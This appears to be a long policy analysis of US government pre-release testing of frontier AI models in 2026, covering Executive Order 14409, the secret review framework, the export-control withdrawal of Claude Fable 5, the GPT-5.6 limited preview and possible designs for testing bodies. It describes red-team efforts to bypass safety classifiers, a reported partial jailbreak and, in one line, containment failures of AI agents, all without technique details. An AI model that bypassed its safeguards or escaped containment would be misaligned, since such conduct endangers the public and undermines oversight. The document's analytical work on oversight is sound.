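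The order adds to the confusion by using a single threshold for two purposes. Officials must find "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered. Crossing it is a finding about the model, but it also triggers a request for access to the model and for a say in who gets it early. The two uses need different amounts of evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold were success in at least half of 20 attempts at a difficult attack. A model whose true success rate was exactly 50% would reach the threshold in only about 59% of such tests. A scientist could report either result with its margin of error, but the designation is yes or no, and a company's launch plans may depend on it.

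A government can also attach stronger consequences to a threshold without changing the test. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* approves of the benchmark partly because a mandatory regime would need one, and calls it "scaffolding" for such a regime. Developers who accept the threshold as a scientific category have reason to ask what consequences a later administration might attach to it.

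Taking part in the process can also look like an endorsement. The order refers to "trusted partners that will have early access to covered frontier models", where "trusted" describes the organisations that receive a model, not the model. But a hospital may conclude that the government vouches for a model if it hears that the NSA has examined it and that banks selected with the government's help are using it. Federal agencies made a similar mistake about FedRAMP's approval of cloud services. Companies benefit from this impression, and Just Security argues that voluntary regulation lets the largest ones "borrow the legitimacy of the state". Ropes & Gray expects that companies that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputations. The order disclaims licensing but does not state that a tested model has no official approval.

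Finally, ambiguity is useful to officials who want credit for controlling a danger without being accused of regulating an industry. They can point to the testing if a covered model causes no harm, and to their lack of power to stop it if it does. The order puts the reassuring heading "Secure Frontier Model Deployment" on a section whose last clause disclaims any power to stop a deployment. On the day of the signing, the White House wrote on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", because that would harm free speech and innovation. This is true of a process that covers a few models, but it leaves open whether the government oversees those few. In July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, promised that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*, although the government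 had already intervened in two releases. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's opposition to regulation with its recognition that it could not ignore the risks.

### Vagueness as a way to secure cooperation

Officials sometimes have good reasons to choose broad wording. The United States and China would probably not both have signed the Bletchley Declaration if it had specified which test results should stop a release. The June order needed the cooperation of companies that could refuse to take part and of a president who had already rejected one draft. Just Security cites press reports that officials cut the planned access period from 90 days to 30, and that this was critical in overcoming the industry's doubts. The order's loose wording let officials see the models first and work out a standard later, whereas a fixed pass mark would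 have required agreement on a standard that nobody yet had.

The range of the order's supporters supports this argument. Londoño liked that it was voluntary, while Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it because he thought the administration had belatedly discovered the need for safeguards it had dismantled. OpenAI called the order an important step and said that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions. These supporters would probably not have agreed on an order that settled who could refuse a release.

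However, the argument justifies only some of the vagueness. Officials had good reason to leave the threshold open in June, since they had not built the benchmark. They did not need to be vague about what a designation means or who decides after the 30 days. AISI had disclaimed responsibility for release decisions, and leading developers still let it test their models. The administration could have put a similar disclaimer in the order without losing cooperation, unless it wanted to keep the option of blocking a release. Vague wording also only postpones disagreement. When officials and a developer later disagree about a particular model, the side with more power will decide what the words meant, and in June the government had more power.

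### The August framework

The voluntary framework was meant to supply the missing details. On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline but would not reveal its contents. Outside observers had expected to see the framework because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

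Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

What the public knows about the contents comes mainly from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports the following:

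- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models are outside the framework, which also states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released.
- During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them.
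- Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

If this account is right, the framework makes designation depend less on measurement. A benchmark can measure how many attacks a model completes, but national security risk depends on much more than the model. A model can also stop being "state-of-the-art" when a rival releases a better one, even though it is still just as capable of breaking into a network. Excluding open models is a policy choice that no capability test could justify, because these are the models a developer cannot recall. If several offices share the review, outsiders may struggle to identify who is accountable for the result.

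Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. Testing a near-final version makes the findings more relevant to real use, but it leaves the developer less time to fix problems. A serious problem found in the last weeks before release would therefore put more pressure on both sides to settle the release decision informally.

### What secrecy does to the distinction

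Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's rules, participants and legal basis, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold. It argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen and that "courts cannot review action they cannot identify". A week later, 28 organisations, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts for national security or confidentiality.

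On 30 October the administration told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Among other grounds, the government cited the exemption for national security secrets, although its official had called the framework unclassified in August. The framework was still unpublished in early November.

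Some of this secrecy is justified. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published benchmark, and foreign hackers would learn from a list of trusted partners where to look for an unreleased model. But neither reason applies to a page explaining who makes each decision and what a designation leads to. CAISI showed in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro that a testing body can publish some information and protect the rest.

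Without such a page, outsiders cannot tell a finding from a decision. Suppose a company delays a launch by six weeks after a government review. The model may have done alarmingly well on the benchmark, or the NSA may have set a low threshold. Officials may have wanted more time for defenders to repair software, or they may have disliked the company. Each explanation calls for a different response, from better safeguards to a lawsuit, but the public would see only the delay. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, which could happen even if the test results were accurate.

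Secrecy also encourages critics to describe the process as one of approval. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) criticizes the administration for not explaining how it will decide which models are "approved for release". The June order does not provide for such an approval. The phrase may still fairly describe what officials do in practice, but only the administration and the companies it briefed can check.

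The secrecy weakens the argument that vague wording helps secure cooperation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears in the industry that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. Foreign governments also lack information about the framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists as unknown whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other countries, which matters to the UK's AISI because it lost access in September.

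Of the 30 withheld records listed in the index, 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director's office. This suggests that companies proposed customers and officials replied with the names they accepted. If so, the joint selection in Section 3 would look more like permission. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so officials were deciding who could use unreleased models five weeks before they finished the framework.

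## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: government intervention in two releases

While officials were still writing the framework, they intervened in the release of two sets of models. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every customer. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the public. The government tested models in both cases but has not published the results. Most of what outsiders know comes from the two companies and from anonymous officials.

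### Testing and talks before the launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor conversations) to block help with cyberattacks. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set these to also block many requests that were probably harmless, expecting that someone who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material.

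In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were unavoidable and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. Its statement does not break down the hours by tester or report what the government's testers concluded.

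Accounts of what officials had told Anthropic vary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to the company who said it had notified the government of the launch date several times and that the government "did not object". Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported a stronger claim by Anthropic, that it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had made clear that this release would be the first test case for the June order. These accounts could all be true. The order did not require permission, so no rule set out what the government committed itself to by staying silent or giving a friendly answer.

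Trust between Anthropic and the government had already deteriorated over access to the earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive the model, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The weakness that researchers then found in Fable 5's safeguards may therefore have triggered the controls without being their only cause.

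### The withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did that the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

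The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, with no further details. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, still an informal adviser to the president, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything.

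At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report syndicated in News Times, says he gave no basis for the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, says he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Both reports could be accurate if the letter named a danger without giving the facts behind it.

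The order did not formally restrict American users, but it took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export controls because they wanted Fable 5 off the market altogether. The demand earlier that day to take both models down supports this reading.

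### What the reported weakness proved

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had also shown the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

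Fox Business gives a much more alarming account, reporting that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, but it cites no test results. Anthropic's claim is more specific, and other researchers could check it if they had the report, but Anthropic had a strong interest in the answer.

Anthropic asked what the technique had allowed Amazon's researchers to do, while officials were more concerned with what users might do if a model as capable as Mythos lost its safeguards. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's capabilities. Any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration, which wanted to be sure the government's own defences were strong enough. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could repeat the demonstration,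 because an attacker who got past its safeguards would have access to a less capable model.

To decide between these positions, officials had to estimate how likely someone was to find a much broader bypass. A limited number of testers had not found one in thousands of hours of work before launch, but the public release gave hundreds of millions of people a chance to try. The discovery of a narrow bypass within days of launch was some evidence that the safeguards had gaps, though Anthropic had predicted gaps of that kind.

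### What changed before access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Ten days later Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in his letter that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), his department's export control office. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected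 organisations.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is little evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against others. Anthropic also reports that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted. CAISI has not published its findings, so readers have only Anthropic's summary.

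The standard for lifting the controls is just as unclear. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can build such safeguards, and Anthropic did not claim to have done so by 30 June. Officials must have settled for less, but they did not say how much less. In mid-June, a source familiar with the administration's thinking had suggested to Axios that an "attitude fix" by Anthropic might be enough without perfect safeguards, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". No test of a model could establish whether Anthropic had met that condition.

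### GPT-5.6: a limited preview at the government's request

The White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The day before the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

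On 26 June OpenAI released the three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, to around 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved each company's participation, and OpenAI had not expected such severe restrictions. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, security teams and foreign partners. The company had agreed to it because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

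The only detailed test results available to the public were OpenAI's, and they could support either side:

- On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model exploits software vulnerabilities, Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing only about a third as many tokens. This fits the description "Mythos-like".
- In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the Critical threshold in its safety framework.
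- OpenAI also spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, a type of AI chip, on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks, and hired outside experts to attack the safeguards.

OpenAI added that no benchmark captures every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. But in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. By his account, any doubts OpenAI may have had about the model would not have prevented a public release on 26 June.

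### The reported "green light"

On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Its source said that CAISI had done additional testing and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A White House official rejected the "green light" description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases rested entirely with the companies.

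The models became available to the public on 9 July, after OpenAI said that government leaders had given it a green light (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the discussions but did not name any. He approved of government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". The changes may have been technical fixes prompted by CAISI's tests, or concessions about customers or access. Without knowing which, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the tests affected the release.

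### Who measured, who decided and under what authority

| | Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Return of access, 26 June to 1 July | GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | GPT-5.6 public release, 9 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured? | Amazon; officials also refer to a government assessment | Anthropic, CAISI and BIS | OpenAI; officials saw the model in advance | OpenAI and, reportedly, CAISI |
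| What did they find? | A way round some safeguards, whose seriousness the two sides dispute | The new classifier stopped the reported technique, according to Anthropic | High cyber capability, but below OpenAI's Critical level | CAISI's findings are unknown |
| What standard applied? | Reportedly, the capability of Mythos | "Appropriate safeguards", with no public definition | Reportedly, "Mythos-like" capability | Unknown |
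| Who decided? | Lutnick | Lutnick | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | OpenAI, according to the White House |
| Under what authority? | Export control law, though lawyers question whether it applies | The same law | None cited | None cited |
| What reasons did the government publish? | None with the order; the press obtained the letter | A short statement by Lutnick | None | None, beyond denying that permission was necessary |
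| What appeal existed? | Applying for a licence or going to court | The same, while the controls lasted | No formal one | No formal one |

S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the controls were not "based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had evaluated it, he pointed to CAISI. Less than a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the 90-minute deadline, so CAISI had little time to examine Amazon's findings, though it may have relied on earlier tests of the model. Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve a letter of this kind.

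The legal authority is also doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule he cited concerns military intelligence users in specified countries, but his letter covered every foreign national. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

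It is also unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user receives only answers, not the model's weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of the answers. The essay finds this argument weak because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert can partly reconstruct its source code.

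Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Another company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic might have won a lawsuit, but it complied and negotiated instead, which was probably the faster way to restore its service.

Four members of the House, two from each party, had sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, what would allow the models to return, and who would decide that. Kessler's testimony addressed the lack of a wider review across departments, but the evaluations and the standard have not been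 published.

### The argument that this is licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. The administration decided which standards the models had to meet, who could get early access and when the public could use them. In his view, the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's consent two weeks later was voluntary "in name only". He worries that a president could use the same power to hold back one company while allowing releases by a competitor in which the president or his family had invested.

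Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute reached a similar conclusion in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that it may be worse than a formal one, which would have public reasons for decisions and a way to appeal them. Nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Londoño thinks that under the informal system, officials who want to punish a developer need only find an existing legal power to use against it.

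After 12 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were under an approval regime, because Anthropic needed a licence to offer them to foreign users and, in practice, to anyone. The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear. The White House official was right that no law or order prevented OpenAI from releasing it, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the government's request as a condition. The government chose the first customers one by one, and OpenAI waited for what it called a green light. A few days later, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the order's process.

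Conner's description therefore fits what happened to these models, but two interventions in one month are too few to establish how officials treat every powerful model. Officials may have continued to intervene, since Anthropic was still working with them in September to widen access to Mythos 5.1.

Londoño's comparison with a formal regime depends partly on who is applying. Anthropic's models were unavailable for less than three weeks and the public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, while a formal review could take months. Anthropic and OpenAI could also send experts to Washington and speak directly to cabinet secretaries. A small developer without those contacts would depend much more on published rules and a right of appeal. Even for a large company, a quick decision is not much help if the outcome depends on how well its chief executive gets on with the administration.

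### The case for acting on incomplete evidence

Administration officials say they did not want to impose the controls, but that Anthropic left them little choice by dismissing a serious warning. One told Fox Business that the company had shown "recklessness". Sacks said it had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, which could help China copy the model.

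There is a good case for acting quickly in such circumstances. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. The warning came from Amazon, which develops its own models but had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had much to lose from a scandal. A careful evaluation would have taken days or weeks, and the model would have stayed in public use throughout. A pause is also reversible, unlike a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

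Officials might act without waiting for proof because a major attack could cost far more than a pause. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause would cost Anthropic and its users $300 million and a major attack would cause $30 billion in damage. The pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such an attack by more than one percentage point. With a difference that large, officials could reasonably order a short pause even if they thought the warning was probably mistaken.

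By the same calculation, a pause helps only if it makes an attack less likely, so they next needed to find out whether it would. Anthropic's tests suggested that attackers could get the same help from models that remained on sale. The pause also took Mythos 5 away from security teams that were using it to find and repair weaknesses, which could make an attack more likely. Without an estimate of how much a withdrawal reduces the risk, a large enough imagined disaster would justify withdrawing almost any capable model.

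The need for speed can explain why the letter of 12 June contained so little evidence. It doesn't explain as well why officials published no reasons on 30 June, when they had had more than two weeks to examine the model. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants rules that require the government to disclose its reasons and let a court review them. Anthropic supports giving the government a legal power to block unsafe releases, so its complaint was about the procedure and the evidence in this case.

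For GPT-5.6, officials had more time. They had been seeing the model for a month, it was not yet in public use, and nobody had reported a new failure of its safeguards. Asking OpenAI to wait while CAISI finished its tests was also much less disruptive than withdrawing a product people already relied on. But with a month's notice, the government could have told OpenAI in advance which tests it would run and what result would end the wait.

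## What the cases imply for government testing bodies

In June 2026, American officials stopped one release and delayed another without publishing a standard or a test result. Two months earlier, the UK's AISI had published detailed results for a similar model but had no power to act on them. The other arrangements divide testing, deciding and publishing differently.

| Case | Who sets the threshold | Who tests | Who decides on release | What becomes public | Who can appeal |
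|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AISI | Nobody | AISI, if the developer cooperates | The developer | Selected results | Nothing to appeal against |
| US, CAISI | Nobody | CAISI, by agreement | The developer | Selected results, since June only on Chinese models | Nothing to appeal against |
| Company frameworks | The company | The company, with some outside testers | Its executives | The framework, with summaries or redacted reports | Nobody outside the company |
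| China, public chatbots | The state | The provider or a hired evaluator; officials may test too | The internet regulator | The standard and the registered services, but not the refusals | Unclear |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | The developer | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the AI Office if it chooses | The developer, unless the Commission intervenes | The rules; the developer's reasons go to the AI Office | The developer, in the EU's courts |
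| US, Executive Order 14409 | The director of the NSA | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The developer, though officials help choose early users | The order, but not the threshold or the framework | No formal route |
| US interventions, June 2026 | Nobody in public | The developers, Amazon and CAISI | The commerce secretary for Fable 5; OpenAI, at the White House's request, for GPT-5.6 | No government test results | Anthropic, through a licence application or a lawsuit; no formal route for OpenAI |

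China is the only case where a published score leads directly to a decision, and that score mostly measures what a chatbot says rather than how much it could help an attacker. AISI and CAISI run more informative tests of dangerous capabilities, but nobody is required to make a decision based on the results.

Appeals also correct excessive caution more easily than excessive risk, because a developer can sometimes challenge a restriction, but a hospital that fears a cyberattack cannot challenge a decision to release a model. Everyone except the developer must rely mainly on published findings to contest a release.

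### Four possible roles

A government can give its testing body one of four roles. A laboratory measures models and publishes the results. An adviser also recommends what to do about a release. An assessor writes a report that another authority must have before it decides on a release. A regulator both tests models and decides whether they can be released. The more a finding can harm a developer or the public, the more legal and procedural support the body needs.

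| | Laboratory | Adviser | Assessor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Model testers and experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biology | Also analysts who study attackers, users and safeguards | Enough of both to keep up with launch dates | Also lawyers, economists and inspectors |
| Access | Models, by agreement before release or by purchase afterwards | Also release plans and data on use | A legal right to the model, its safeguards and company records | The same right, continuing after release |
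| Legal powers | None essential | A right to a written reply | A rule that the decision must wait for the report | Power to permit, restrict and withdraw models |
| Independence | Its own choice of tests and publication dates | Protection from dismissal over unwelcome advice | Funding and appointments outside the developer's control; findings nobody else can edit | Protection from both industry and politicians |
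| Transparency | Methods, results and a list of models tested | Also the advice and the reply | The report, with reasons for any redactions | Standards in advance and reasons for each decision |
| Appeal | A chance to correct factual errors | A chance to respond | A repeat test or a second assessor | An independent review, then the courts |
| Liability | For leaks and accidents during tests | The same, but not for honest advice | Also for careless or dishonest assessments | Also for breaking its own rules; the developer stays liable for its product |

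### A laboratory that measures and publishes

AISI and CAISI both have this role. A government can set up a laboratory quickly because doing so takes money and expertise but hardly any new law. But a laboratory without legal protection is easy to weaken. AISI lost access to some new models when the White House intervened, and the Trump administration held back CAISI's reports.

A bill by the Republican senator Todd Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell would write CAISI into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An administration could no longer abolish the centre on its own, but it could still delay a report. A stronger law would set a deadline for publishing results and require a list of every model tested, including any whose results had to stay secret. Readers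 could then tell whether the centre was publishing only what suited the government.

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish a new institute, according to LawAI (2026), and a small first unit was at work by early August. The unit draws on the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. The government wants the institute to provide technical expertise and support risk assessment while remaining separate from the authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act.

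The first unit does not yet have that separation. Both agencies have enforcement powers, and the Federal Network Agency is central to enforcing the AI Act in Germany. If a developer voluntarily shared a model, the agency might use the test results to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. LawAI suggests that the institute give the two agencies only general findings that do not concern a particular developer. This would reassure developers, but testers who found a serious fault in one model would have to keep it from the officials best placed to act. The institute could make an exception for imminent danger, provided it told developers about the exception before they shared anything.

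German public-sector pay is another obstacle, because salaries for AI safety specialists have risen by 45% since 2023. LawAI favours making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions. With suitable legislation, such a company could pay more than a ministry and carry unspent money into the next year. Proposals for its budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, similar to AISI's. But the government, as sole owner, would appoint the director and could issue instructions, so the company would still be under political control unless its founding documents ruled out instructions about test results.

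Germany has not settled what the institute will test. The National Security Council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity, while outside proposals add loss of control and weapons, including biological ones. LawAI would also include specialised models, such as those that could help design new pathogens. This uncertainty may discourage developers, who want to know whether they are dealing with a scientific partner or a future regulator.

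A testing body can also cause harm while it evaluates a model. LawAI lists AISI, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among the organisations that disclosed serious containment failures of AI agents in the summer of 2026. Even a body whose findings are not binding needs rules for containing the models it tests, and its government should decide in advance who compensates outsiders after an accident.

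### An adviser that also recommends

A laboratory might report that a model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. An adviser would also recommend that the developer withhold the model from the public until its filters improve. To recommend this responsibly, the adviser needs to know who would use the model, how well the safeguards work and what attackers can already do with other models. AISI's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview covered little of this.

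Outside experts declined to endorse the main evidence for aducanumab, but the FDA approved the drug anyway and published its reasons. The chief information security officer responsible for HealthCare.gov recommended against launching the site. It launched anyway, and the public learned of the recommendation later through congressional testimony. An adviser without a veto therefore needs the right to a prompt written explanation when the decision-maker rejects its advice.

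Advice can also be too influential. If officials or developers always follow it, the adviser in effect decides, but it doesn't have a deciding authority's duties and no one can appeal its decisions. After an accident, the developer can say the government recommended the release. An adviser may also be tempted to present its measurements in a way that supports its recommendation, so it should publish the two separately.

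None of the main proposals limits a testing body to this role. German proposals come close, because they would have the new institute regularly brief the federal government on AI risks, but those briefings would inform general policy rather than the release of a particular model.

### An assessor whose report must come first

If the law requires a test report before a deployment decision, nobody can skip the test or claim not to have known the result. The assessor must then be fast enough not to delay every launch, and independent of both the developer and the authority that decides on deployment.

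Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes adding outside assessors to the process under Executive Order 14409. She objects that the order lets the director of the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Under her proposal, the Defense Department would designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a national security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE, to assess models. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers because their contracts limit outside work. NIST would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get models early.

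These centres depend on the government instead, which is a weakness because the pressure on CAISI came from the administration, not from developers. Liu would leave the "final authorization" to federal agencies, as in FedRAMP, but the executive order disclaims any new permitting requirement. The centres could check whether a model met the threshold, but Congress would have to create any formal authorization that followed.

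In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a different source of assessors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. This would avoid the weakness of FedRAMP's arrangement, which lets companies shop for a lenient auditor. But the fee would be optional, so a developer that feared a strict audit could stay out unless a law or a large customer required one.

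Garcia and Siegel Singh look to private auditors partly because they expect two Supreme Court decisions to weaken independent agencies. After *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to fire members of independent commissions. But the clearinghouse would still be a federal body, and an administration could pressure auditors by threatening their accreditation.

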